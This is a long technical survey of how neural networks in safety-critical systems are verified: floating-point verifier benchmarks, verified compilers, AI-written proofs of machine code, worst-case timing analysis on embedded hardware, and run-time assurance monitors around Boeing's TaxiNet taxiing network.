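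The program satisfies its assertion in 450 tasks and violates it in the other 462. The researchers knew most of these answers from exhaustive tests, from counterexamples or from the way they had built the task, but for 125 of the tasks labelled safe they had to rely on verifiers that assume exact arithmetic. In 2 of 208 tasks with known counterexamples, none of the counterexamples still broke the property after the conversion to C, and the researchers dropped both tasks.

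Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. A false alarm is a report of a fault that does not exist, and a false proof is a verdict of "safe" on a faulty program.

| Tool | Correct verdicts | False alarms | False proofs | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
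| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%. Half of the tools made mistakes. PeSCo's 10 false proofs are worse than CBMC's 121 false alarms, because a false alarm wastes a developer's time but a false proof could put a faulty network into an aircraft. All 10 false proofs were on logic puzzles that the researchers had encoded as networks.

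Of the tools that made no mistakes, ESBMC has the best record. The table shows its 2024 version. All the researchers help develop ESBMC, though they ran it as an outside user would. Older versions were much less reliable. The 2022 version reported 234 faulty programs as safe because of a bug in one of its proof methods, which went undetected until the first NeuroCodeBench came out. The 2025 version solved 231 tasks but gave ten false proofs, and the 2026 version made no mistakes but solved only 114. Evidence that a verifier is sound therefore applies only to the version tested, as does evidence about a deployed model.

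### Mathematical functions and network size

Many networks use functions such as exp and tanh, which a C program takes from a standard library. The 1999 C standard leaves the accuracy of these functions to the library's implementers, so a verifier has to make assumptions about their results. The verifier CBMC often assumes that a function could return any number. If a tool lets tanh return 5, although its true range is −1 to 1, it will report faults that cannot occur.

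Manino and colleagues gave the tools the source code of a real library, MUSL. CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, with little change in the number of correct ones. But PeSCo's wrong verdicts rose from 10 to 45 and CPAChecker's from 0 to 17, and three tools returned no verdicts. The tools also had more code to analyse. A correct proof that relies on MUSL's code covers the deployed program only if that program also uses MUSL.

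Network size is the bigger obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the tasks on single layers with 2 to 10 inputs, 3% of those on networks trained for control problems such as landing a spacecraft, and none of the 35 on networks that predict how a system's state will evolve. In one group of small networks, ESBMC could prove properties only for those with layers of four units, which have at most 77 parameters, though it found counterexamples in some larger ones. Verifiers that work on the mathematical model routinely handle the collision-avoidance networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each.

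The difference comes partly from the level of detail. A mathematical verifier treats a ReLU network as linear formulas with two cases per unit, while a software verifier also has to represent how the processor computes each product. Multiplying two single-precision numbers means multiplying two 24-digit binary numbers, which takes up to 24 × 24 = 576 products of single bits. A layer that passes 100 numbers to 100 units has 10,000 multiplications, or up to 5.76 million bit products, before any additions or rounding. Manino and colleagues plan to adapt the mathematical verifiers' methods, such as linear bounds, to floating-point code.

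### Verification as a programming-language problem

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that faster solvers alone won't fix this, because the tools for training, specifying, verifying and running a network use different languages with no formal connection between them. The implementation gap is one result, because nothing translates a verified ONNX file back into the original program.

They describe a similar *embedding gap* between the quantities in a requirement and the numbers that a network receives. A requirement for the collision warning might specify a distance of 30 metres, while the network receives 0.3 because other code has divided the distance by 100. A full proof must show that the network has some property, that the network together with its conversion code has a corresponding property in metres, and that the whole program is therefore safe. Most tools address only the first of these.

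Their ideal is a single language for the network, its training and its specification, with a compiler that would reject any program that lacked a proof that it meets its specification. If the specification assumed exact real numbers, a program that used floating-point numbers would fail this check, because floating-point arithmetic follows different laws. The developer would have to write a specification that allowed for rounding.

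Cordeiro and colleagues admit that such a language would struggle to replace established tools. As a more realistic first step, they propose that each component come with a formal statement of what it requires and guarantees, ideally with a proof, much like the documentation engineers expect for a valve or a bearing. None of the tools they compared in 2025 had all five features they wanted: precise definitions, a way across each of the two gaps, proofs that another program can check, and support for training. α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 verification competition, had none.

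### Verified compilers

A proof about C code does not cover the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions. The helicopter project found that the compiler's choices can affect rounding.

A *verified compiler* comes with a proof that, for every valid source program, the machine code behaves only in ways the source allows. Any property proved of the C code's behaviour then holds for the machine code too. The proof establishes semantics preservation for all valid programs and all inputs, whereas the helicopter team could check it only on samples. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert, which dates from 2005, showed that such a proof is possible for a realistic optimising C compiler. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that CompCert's proof is about eight times as long as the compiler.

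For a small network on an embedded processor, a converter could produce the C code and CompCert could compile it. If engineers verified the C code, they would not need to prove the converter correct.

Networks on GPUs and TPUs usually depend on more specialised software, such as Google's compiler XLA, which automatically selects an algorithm for each operation. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that using XLA or the matrix arithmetic library OpenBLAS without verification would break every formal guarantee. They suggest either verifying them or generating equally fast code directly from the specification. A verified compiler could have prevented a fault like the one in Claude's top-k operation. The SONNX group's verified operators cover part of the problem.

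Engineers can also prove properties of the machine code, so the proof does not depend on the compiler being correct. These proofs are much longer because machine code has many small steps, which made this approach impractical for most software when people had to write the proofs themselves.

### Proofs written by AI

Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would change the economics of verification. A language model may write a nonsensical proof, but a small, separately verified program checks every step and rejects invalid proofs, so the model can try again.

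Ten months later, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs used to take years of expert effort, which made them impractical for most real projects. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, though they proved that it meets its specification, which is a much stronger property than the one Claude proved for most of these libraries.

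Claude started from existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library random data and check for crashes. It turned each test into a claim about every input, then proved the claim. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Testing could not check all of these inputs, since there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million of them.

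The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical program has 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

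Other groups soon published similar work on more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program for x86, the processor family in most servers and many personal computers. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that proved more than the absence of crashes. Its agents proved that the machine code of the Signal messaging protocol's reference library has several security properties, such as authentication. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust.

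The amount of expert labour that verification required, which kept most software unverified, is therefore no longer a general obstacle. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. In the first version of NeuroCodeBench, for example, two lunar lander tasks had lost the exponents from some of their numbers, which left input conditions that no value could meet. Any assertion about such a program is trivially true, and a proof checker would accept a proof of it.

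*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) recommends that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties have been proved. Keles points out that even CompCert and seL4 had bugs, despite years of expert review. Proofs about machine code remove the need to trust a compiler, but they still depend on an accurate description of the processor and operating system.

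### From safe code to correct output

A proof of memory safety does not show that a prediction is correct. The altered collision warning program that gave no warning at 10 metres would pass such a proof, because it does a few sums and exits normally every time. An attempt to prove that the program could not crash could have exposed the Ariane 5 failure, but not the Patriot or Claude failures, because those two programs kept running while they gave wrong results.

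For every permitted input, the code that runs a network must produce an output within a stated error of the trained model's formula. This is more manageable than a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, which nobody can write. Engineers could combine a proof that the code meets its specification with the results of a mathematical verifier.

For the original collision warning, for example, interval bounds proved that the exact score is at least 1 for gaps of 29 to 31 metres and speeds of 19 to 21 metres per second. A single-precision program for this network rounds only in three subtractions, because multiplying by 2 or 0.5 is exact here. Together, these roundings change the score by less than 0.000002, so the program's score is at least 0.999998 and the alarm always sounds in this range. The software verifier has to bound only the rounding error, which is easier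 than proving directly that the alarm sounds.

Parts of such a proof already exist for larger networks. The CORE-MATH library computes functions such as exp and tanh with formally verified algorithms, and Murray's limits cover sums in any order. Proofs written in Rocq or Lean could avoid the size problem that the automatic tools ran into. CBMC and ESBMC unroll a loop into separate steps, so a loop over a million weights produces an enormous formula. A written proof can use a single argument to limit the error added by each pass, however many passes there are.

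The AI-written proofs are only indirect evidence that this would work for inference code. Reading XML and encrypting messages mostly involve bytes and integers, whereas a proof about a network has to track rounding errors through every layer.

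## Worst-case running time on embedded hardware

A proof about a program's output does not show when the output will arrive. The collision warning leaves a driver about 0.17 seconds to brake. If the computer correctly determines that the alarm should sound but takes 0.2 seconds to do so, the car will hit the obstacle before the driver touches the brake.

A *hard real-time* system must meet every deadline. *Safety Considerations for WCET Evaluation Methods in Avionic Equipment* (Jean, Girbal and colleagues, 2015) classifies most safety-critical avionics as hard real-time and treats a single missed deadline at system level as a potentially catastrophic failure.

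A growth rate in O-notation cannot show that a program meets its deadline, and an average running time can hide missed deadlines. Suppose a controller must answer every 10 milliseconds, and its program takes 5 milliseconds in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 50 milliseconds in the other. The average is 5.045 milliseconds, about half the limit, but at 100 runs a second the controller misses a deadline about once every ten seconds. The average times on the care labels have the same weakness. Engineers need the worst-case execution time, which they can estimate by analysing the program or measuring its running time.

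### Analysis and measurement

*Static timing analysis* works from the machine code without running it. *A framework to experiment optimizations for real-time and embedded software* (2010) describes how OTAWA, an open-source tool, does this. It decodes the program and builds a graph in which each node is a block of instructions that always run in sequence, and each edge shows that one block can follow another. The analyst supplies the largest number of passes through each loop, and a model of the processor gives the longest time for each block. In the usual method, the bound is then

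T = max Σ n_b · c_b,

where c_b is the longest time for block b in clock cycles, n_b is how often the program runs it, and the maximum is over all paths through the graph. If a ReLU takes 3 cycles for a negative number and 5 for a positive one, the analysis counts 5 for every unit, even if no input makes every unit positive.

The bound on running time is reliable only if the loop limits and the processor model are accurate. If an analyst enters 100 passes for a loop that can run 101 times, the bound is too low. Many chips have no suitable processor model.

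*Measurement* needs no model. Engineers run the program many times on the real hardware, take the longest running time and add a margin, such as 20%. However, the tests can miss a rare slow case. If one occurs once in a million runs, 100,000 test runs have about a 90% chance of missing it, while a controller that runs 100 times a second would encounter it about every three hours. The measurements would not show whether the margin is enough to cover it.

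### Why running time varies

Much of the variation comes from memory. A *cache* is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, so the time to read a weight depends on what the program did before. In a multicore processor, several cores usually share the main memory and sometimes have to wait for one another. Because of this *interference*, a program's running time depends on what unrelated programs are doing. Graphics processors add hardware schedulers that divide the work among thousands of lanes. Manufacturers generally don't publish the scheduling rules, so an analyst cannot model them.

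Some programs also request memory while they run. The software that grants these requests may have to search for a free block, and how long the search takes depends on earlier requests. A 2021 paper in the proceedings of a French doctoral session, ETR's *Session des doctorants*, gives this variation as one reason not to use a standard machine learning engine, such as TensorFlow's, in an aircraft.

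Even arithmetic can take a variable amount of time. In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) converted networks to C and ran them on Patmos, a processor designed to have predictable timing. One network drove a small racing car and had to produce each output within 100 milliseconds. Floating-point operations are hard to time, so without a particular software library the analysis was too inaccurate to guarantee the deadline.

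The worst-case running time of many neural networks is easier to bound than that of ordinary programs. A layer does the same number of multiplications for every input, so the loop limits follow from the layer sizes. The only branches may be those in the ReLUs, and the developer can reserve all the memory in advance. By contrast, the running time of loopy belief propagation has no limit unless the programmer sets a maximum number of rounds.

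### A bound for a small network

A network with 100 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output unit has 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100 weights. Suppose the processor runs at 100 MHz, multiplying by one weight and adding the product takes at most 12 cycles when the weight is in the cache, and fetching from main memory takes 48 more. Each fetch brings eight neighbouring weights into the cache.

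The controller must act every 10 milliseconds. Its other code needs up to 3 milliseconds, which leaves 7 for the network.

| Hardware and what the analyst can prove | First layer (cycles) | Second layer (cycles) | Output (cycles) | Total time | Within 7 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights in fast memory | 120,000 | 120,000 | 1,200 | 2.4 ms | yes |
| Cache, with one fetch for every eight weights | 180,000 | 180,000 | 1,824 | 3.6 ms | yes |
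| The same, but three other cores may go first at each fetch | 360,000 | 360,000 | 3,696 | 7.2 ms | no |
| Cache, but any weight might need a fetch | 600,000 | 600,000 | 6,000 | 12.1 ms | no |

The second and last rows can describe the same program on the same chip, with the difference being how much the analyst can prove about the cache. Adding the layers' bounds is valid only if each bound holds for any state the previous layer could leave the processor in.

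A faster processor shortens only part of the running time. At 200 MHz the arithmetic takes half as long, but a fetch from the same memory still takes 480 nanoseconds, so the bound in the second row would fall by a third rather than by half, from 3.6 to 2.4 milliseconds.

### ACETONE

Valot and colleagues generated code for their helicopter load network with ACETONE, which turns a description of a trained network into plain C that OTAWA can then analyse. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (*ACETONE*, 2022) designed the tool so that engineers can trace and time the code it generates.

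The early version in ETR's proceedings handled only fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives every output of the previous layer. It used the same 93 lines of C for each network, and a script wrote the layer sizes and weights into separate files as constants. A reviewer could therefore check the 93 lines once and reuse that review for other networks. Later versions generate code for each layer in the order of the network's description and keep intermediate results in fixed-size arrays.

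The researchers tested the early version on 100 network designs with 3 to 100 layers, and on ten collision-avoidance networks for ACAS Xu. OTAWA bounded the worst-case running time at 29.3 million cycles for a design with six layers of 50 units, and at 136.7 million for one with layers of up to 128 units.

It is unclear whether these bounds cover one answer or all 1,000 test samples. At 100 MHz, the larger network would take up to 1.37 seconds per answer if its bound covers one answer, which is too long for a system that updates its advice once a second, but only 1.4 milliseconds if it covers all 1,000. Both readings look odd. The smaller network has 13,000 multiplications, so its bound allows about 2,260 cycles per multiplication if it covers one answer and 2.3 if it covers all 1,000. A simple processor would need to fetch the weight, multiply and add the product, and 2.3 cycles is very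 few for that. Until this is settled, the figures cannot be used to show that the networks would meet a deadline.

The same tests compared ACETONE with Keras2C, another tool that converts networks to C. OTAWA could not bound the worst-case running time of Keras2C's code because the code called library functions whose loop limits the researchers did not have. Keras2C also needed to allocate memory at run time for large networks. For the larger collision-avoidance network, its program took up 679 kilobytes, compared with 160 for ACETONE's.

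However, Keras2C was much faster on average. It ran the larger network in 0.032 milliseconds, while ACETONE took 0.80 milliseconds, about 25 times as long. For the smaller network, ACETONE took about 18 times as long. The paper calls Keras2C's times "slightly better", which understates the difference, though it also warns that its timing method was unreliable. If these ratios are even roughly right, this early version of ACETONE gave up a lot of speed to be easy to analyse.

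Later work reduced the running time. De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*, include image and audio networks, as well as ACAS Xu, among their test cases. They rewrote convolutions as matrix multiplications, which cut the measured time by 50% on average. A version that divided the matrices into blocks to suit the processor's vector registers and caches cut it by 98%. Formulas for choosing the block sizes then reduced cache misses, which force the processor to fetch data from slower memory, by up to 60%.

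The improvements of 50% and 98% are in measured times, which do not bound the worst case. De Albuquerque Silva's doctoral thesis, summarised in ISAE-SUPAERO's *Soutenance de thèse* (2024), predicts the number of memory accesses and cache misses, a step towards bounding the faster code's running time. In the small example above, knowing the number of misses reduced the bound from 12.1 to 3.6 milliseconds.

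The deployment toolchain Aidge has integrated the approach, according to DATE's *W03 Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning*.

### Dividing a network among cores

*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) extends ACETONE to run parts of a network in parallel. The paper describes aviation as moving from single-core to multicore processors but not yet ready for dedicated accelerators. The generator assigns each layer to a core before the program runs, and a core that needs another core's result waits for a flag in shared memory.

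They tried it on an image network based on GoogLeNet, whose *inception modules* each have four independent branches. OTAWA's bounds for one core were:

| Part of the network | Bound (millions of cycles) |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 8,160 |
| Second convolution | 15,900 |
| First inception module | 2,015 |
| Second inception module | 2,769 |
| All other layers | 184 |
| **Total** | **29,028** |

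Using four cores reduced the total worst-case bound by only 8%, to about 26,800 million cycles. The two large convolutions account for 83% of the original bound, and the schedule did not divide them. The bound fell by 46% for the part of the network from just before the first inception module to the end of the second.

These bounds are for a simple ARM chip. Even at a billion cycles per second, far faster than that chip runs, the network could take up to 29 seconds on one core and 27 on four. Neither version would be guaranteed to be fast enough for a runway detector that had to produce a result every second.

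Aït-Aïssa and colleagues ran the program on a different chip, a Texas Instruments processor with four faster cores. OTAWA had no model of this processor, so the study's bound is for one chip and its measurements are from another. The measurements therefore cannot confirm the bound or show how cautious it is.

The overall gain on the real chip was again 8%, but in the parallel part it was 31% instead of 46%. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues attribute the difference to cores having to wait to write until the recipient had read the previous data. The calculated bound seems to leave out some of this waiting. That is a more serious problem than the smaller gain, because a worst-case bound has to include every delay.

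The analysis also largely leaves out interference, adding a margin to each layer's bound and leaving precise study to others. On the real chip, the cores slowed one another heavily while copying the input. Another layer, which joins the outputs of the second inception module, took about 500,000 cycles in nine of ten runs and far more in the tenth, a slowdown that a test of only a few runs could easily have missed.

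### An accelerator open to inspection

An *accelerator* is a chip or circuit built for one kind of work, here matrix multiplication. Makers of most accelerators, like makers of graphics processors, disclose little about how their hardware works inside. In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) chose a design with a public hardware description. It runs on an *FPGA*, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Aircraft makers already use FPGAs, and the aviation company Daedalean runs image networks on an accelerator inspired by this one.

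The accelerator originally depended on the compiler TVM, which transforms a network so many times that a reviewer struggles to trace the result. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues wrote a simpler compiler. It pads each matrix with zeros, splits it into 16 × 16 blocks and writes the blocks out in a fixed order. Each step produces a file that a reviewer can inspect. All data has a fixed place in memory, and the multiplications use 8-bit integers with 32-bit sums.

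Because the hardware description is public, an analyst can simulate every clock cycle and see which numbers the circuit is multiplying. For LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, the matrix operations took 2,972 cycles, with up to 256 multiplications per cycle. The whole calculation took 6,358 cycles, or 9.8 microseconds at 650 MHz.

That figure leaves out the time needed to move data to and from main memory. LeNet-5 has about 61,000 weights of one byte each. If the memory delivered eight bytes per cycle, loading them would take about 7,700 cycles, longer than the entire calculation. The figure also leaves out the time the host computer needs to rearrange the data at two points between layers.

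One simulated run does not establish a worst-case bound, but it could contribute to one if the cycle count were proved to be the same for every image. An analyst might be able to prove this from the hardware description, because the accelerator executes the same instructions for every image. An outside analyst could not attempt such a proof for a closed chip, whose hardware description is not available. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues leave formal verification of the hardware to future work.

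### The cost of caution

Critics object that strict bounds waste hardware. In the small example, an analyst who knows nothing about the cache has to reserve 12.1 milliseconds for a program that never needs more than 3.6. The developer then has to buy a faster processor or shrink the network, which may cause it to make more mistakes. Developers often can't use the fastest chips at all, because nobody outside the manufacturer can model them.

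Engineers can make the hardware more predictable instead of accepting a very cautious bound. They can reserve a core for the network and limit how often the other cores use the shared memory. Without that limit, the other cores could still delay every fetch the network makes from memory. Leaving the other three cores of a four-core chip idle removes their interference but gives up three quarters of the chip's processing capacity.

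Engineers can also accept that the network may occasionally be late and prepare for it. A *watchdog timer* is a counter that triggers a response unless the program resets it in time. Suppose a controller has 10 milliseconds to act and a simple backup rule needs at most 1. The watchdog must then start the backup within 9 milliseconds, and the engineers need a proven bound on the running time of the backup but not of the network. The response must also be fast. Restarting the Patriot's computer took at least a minute, which would be too slow to prevent a car crash.

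This arrangement works well when a simple backup is safe, as when a parking aid stops the car. It works less well when only the network can do the job, or when several delays occur at once. An emergency may activate several programs together, and the extra memory traffic could make the network late just when the backup is least able to handle the situation.

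## An aircraft taxiing under a neural network and a run-time monitor

A watchdog timer guards against late answers from a network, and a run-time monitor guards against wrong ones in the same way. Some engineers propose proving that the monitor, the switch and the backup around the network are correct, instead of proving anything about the network itself. Boeing and the avionics company Collins Aerospace tried this on TaxiNet, a network that helps to steer an aircraft along a runway.

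### Simplex

Engineers call this design the *Simplex architecture*. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the term to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, and its use in aerospace to Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. A developer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been proved correct. The fast program can reorder items but cannot add, delete or change them. When it finishes, a checker reads the list once. If any item is out of order, or if the fast program misses its deadline, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore always correct, even when the fast program fails. For a million items, the check takes just under a million comparisons, while bubble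 sort can need about 500 billion.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody can tell from the angle alone whether it is right. The safety nets for collision avoidance could check each situation during operation only because a complete table of right answers existed. Sha's solution is to check the state a command would lead to. The system rejects a command only if it would take the aircraft outside the region where the backup can still keep control. The Boeing 777 uses this principle. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the limits the secondary one can handle.

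### The aviation standard

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a version of this design for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, calls the approach *run-time assurance*. It places four parts around the unproved component:

- The *input manager* rejects sensor data that is impossible or inconsistent.
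- The *safety monitor* compares the behaviour of the component, or of the whole aircraft, with a threshold.
- The *recovery function* is the backup.
- The *switch* passes on the commands of either the component or the backup.

The designer sets two limits. The aircraft must never cross the outer limit, such as the edge of the runway. When it crosses the inner limit, the monitor switches to the backup, which has to keep the aircraft within the outer limit using only the space between the two.

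The designer must also calculate the system's coverage:

D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

Each R is the set of states in which one backup will reliably keep the aircraft safe, and each M is the set in which one monitor will reliably detect misbehaviour. The aircraft may operate only in D, the set of states where it has both a reliable backup and a reliable monitor. This formula doesn't account for the aircraft's movement between the fault and the switch to a backup. ASTM therefore has a separate requirement to quantify every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

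The unproved component can even be a person. One of ASTM's examples is ground collision avoidance, which the US Air Force uses on its F-16s. The pilot flies until impact is imminent. An autopilot then flies the aircraft clear of the ground and returns control to the pilot.

### TaxiNet

TaxiNet's camera is on the aircraft's right wing and faces forward. From each image, the network estimates the *cross-track error*, the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the *heading error*, the angle between its nose and the runway. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that TaxiNet keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

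A simple controller turns the estimates into a steering angle. *SAVER* (2024), which describes a sampling tool for checking networks, gives the formula as

steering angle = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

where p is the cross-track error in metres and θ is the heading error in degrees. An aircraft 5 metres to one side and pointing 10 degrees further away gets a correction of 8.1 degrees. If the network mistook which side of the centreline the aircraft was on, and which way it pointed, the controller would apply the same 8.1 degrees in the wrong direction.

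The version of the network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) takes images of 360 × 200 pixels and has about 100 layers and over two million parameters. Researchers who want proofs use a much smaller version that takes images of 8 × 16 pixels. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) recounts that earlier studies of the smaller version guaranteed that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions under normal conditions. The guarantee does not extend to bad images. In *SAVER*'s test, with random noise in the pixels, an aircraft starting 5 metres off the centreline had less than a 90% chance of getting within 1 metre of it over the next 100 metres.

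### The monitors and the backup

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the protection that Collins Aerospace built around the full network. Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network, and a fourth checks the network's input.

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity that GPS reports | First choice |
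| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or has the larger error; also resets the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When both of the others are unavailable |
| Confidence | Compares the camera input with the training data | To let the network resume after an intervention |

The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow quickly. If its accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, its position estimate is off by 1 metre after 14 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute.

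A selector continually picks the position estimate with the highest confidence. A *contingency manager* then issues one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. It bases the command on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked now. SLOW shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops.

The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that the code meets those specifications. They used the AGREE tool to verify the contracts between the parts, which state what each part assumes and guarantees. The proofs do not cover the network or establish that a position estimate is accurate. Cofer describes the monitors' algorithms as "verified (or verifiable)", so it is unclear how many had been verified.

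The team tested the design with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer reports individual runs rather than a failure rate, so the runs show that the mechanism works but not how often it would fail.

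The US defence research agency DARPA funded the work and reported on tests in simulation and on a small aircraft. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the aircraft steered around an obstacle on its path and stopped when someone obscured the camera or added noise to its images. The tests combined tools from Collins, the University of California, Berkeley, and the company SGT. DARPA does not say how much each contributed or how many trials were run. Its programme manager said important work remained before such technologies could be deployed.

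Boeing has continued the work on a larger aircraft. In 2025 it tested automatic taxiing on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA facility in California, with pilots on board. One reason to automate taxiing is that ground operations account for more than 10% of deaths in commercial aviation (Boeing, 2025). *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* (Warwick) reports that the demonstrations used machine learning and were part of a joint project with EASA on what regulators should require.

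### Whether the backup acts in time

The whole arrangement is safe only under one condition: from every state the aircraft can reach before the monitor has detected the fault and switched, the backup must still be able to recover. For a backup that brakes in a straight line, this means

c + e + (vt + v²/2b) sin θ < w.

Here c is the cross-track error at which the monitor triggers, e is the largest error in the monitor's estimate, v is the speed, t is the delay from trigger to braking, b is the braking rate, θ is the heading error and w is half the width of the runway. The term in brackets is the distance the aircraft covers before it stops.

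Rober and colleagues put the runway edge 10 metres from the centreline and the speed at 5 metres per second. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers a faster case, 25 knots (12.86 metres per second) on a wet runway at dusk. Suppose the monitor's error is at most 1 metre and the brakes slow the aircraft by 1 metre per second every second.

| Speed | Delay | Heading error | Distance to stop | Sideways movement | Latest safe trigger |
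|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1 s | 10° | 17.5 m | 3.0 m | 6.0 m |
| 5 m/s | 3 s | 10° | 27.5 m | 4.8 m | 4.2 m |
| 12.86 m/s | 1 s | 3° | 95.6 m | 5.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 12.86 m/s | 1 s | 10° | 95.6 m | 16.6 m | none |

In the last row, the aircraft leaves the runway even if the monitor triggers exactly on the centreline. If the wet surface halved the braking rate, the third row would have no safe trigger either.

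These figures assume a constant heading, but a faulty network can change the heading. In the model that Rober and colleagues use, the wheels can turn by up to 12 degrees and the front and back wheels are 5 metres apart, so a hard turn at 5 metres per second changes the heading by about 12 degrees every second. If the network causes a hard turn on the centreline and the wheels stay turned, braking must start within 2 seconds. With a 1-second delay, the monitor has to trigger when the aircraft is about half a metre off-centre, which is less than the monitor's error. A backup that also straightens the wheels immediately has just under 2.6 seconds. Even then, the aircraft is 1.3 metres off-centre at the latest possible trigger, which is less than the 1.5 metres the aircraft may stray under a healthy TaxiNet.

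A monitor that used only position would therefore stop the aircraft either too late or constantly. It also needs the heading, which is why predicting the stopping point matters so much in Cofer's design. A human monitor could also be too late. In Boeing's planned system, pilots would watch the aircraft constantly, as they do with an autopilot. If a pilot needed 1.5 seconds to react, a 2-second limit would leave half a second to notice the fault.

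### Bounds that move to other parts

The calculation requires someone to establish the monitor's largest error, the delay on the real hardware and the braking rate in the rain, but not to prove that TaxiNet is accurate. Nagarajan and colleagues say that the parts around the network need the same assurance level as the function the network performs. If an undetected failure would be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and backup must all meet level A, and the delay needs a worst-case bound.

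Some recent designs move even more of the burden into the monitor. GUARDIAN, the system of Rober and colleagues, corrects the steering instead of braking:

1. A network verifier calculates every estimate the network could give if an attacker had changed each pixel by up to a set amount.
2. The program widens this range by the network's normal error, which gives a region that must contain the true position and heading.
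3. A function calculated in advance indicates from which states some steering can keep the aircraft on the runway despite the worst disturbances.
4. If the planned steering could lead out of those states from anywhere in the region, the program substitutes the safest steering.

In simulation, an attack drove the aircraft off the runway when it was unprotected, but GUARDIAN kept it on the runway. Each step typically took about 0.032 seconds on a desktop processor, within the 0.1 seconds available, but this figure is not an upper bound.

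GUARDIAN needs a verified limit on the network's error, the kind of property Simplex was supposed to make unnecessary. It also runs a network verifier in flight, so any difference between the verifier's arithmetic and the deployed network's weakens the monitor's guarantee. The computation needed for the function in step 3 also grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 values per variable, the taxiing model's three variables need a million grid points, and six would need a trillion.

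*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses similar mathematics to choose the controller before it is put into use. Some controller settings kept the aircraft on the runway under the worst perception errors, while others took it off because the controller over-corrected or a wrong estimate hid a drift. The comparison used an error coverage of 0.997. If that means the assumed limits contain 99.7% of the network's errors, then at ten images a second an estimate would fall outside them, where the guarantee does not apply, about every 33 seconds on average.

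### A second source for the position

A monitor can catch a wrong position only if it has a better one to compare it with. On a runway, it can get one from GPS and a runway database, which give the distance to the centreline without a camera. The aircraft still needs the network because the monitor can be less precise, since it only has to stop the aircraft before the runway's edge, and because the network can keep steering when GPS fails.

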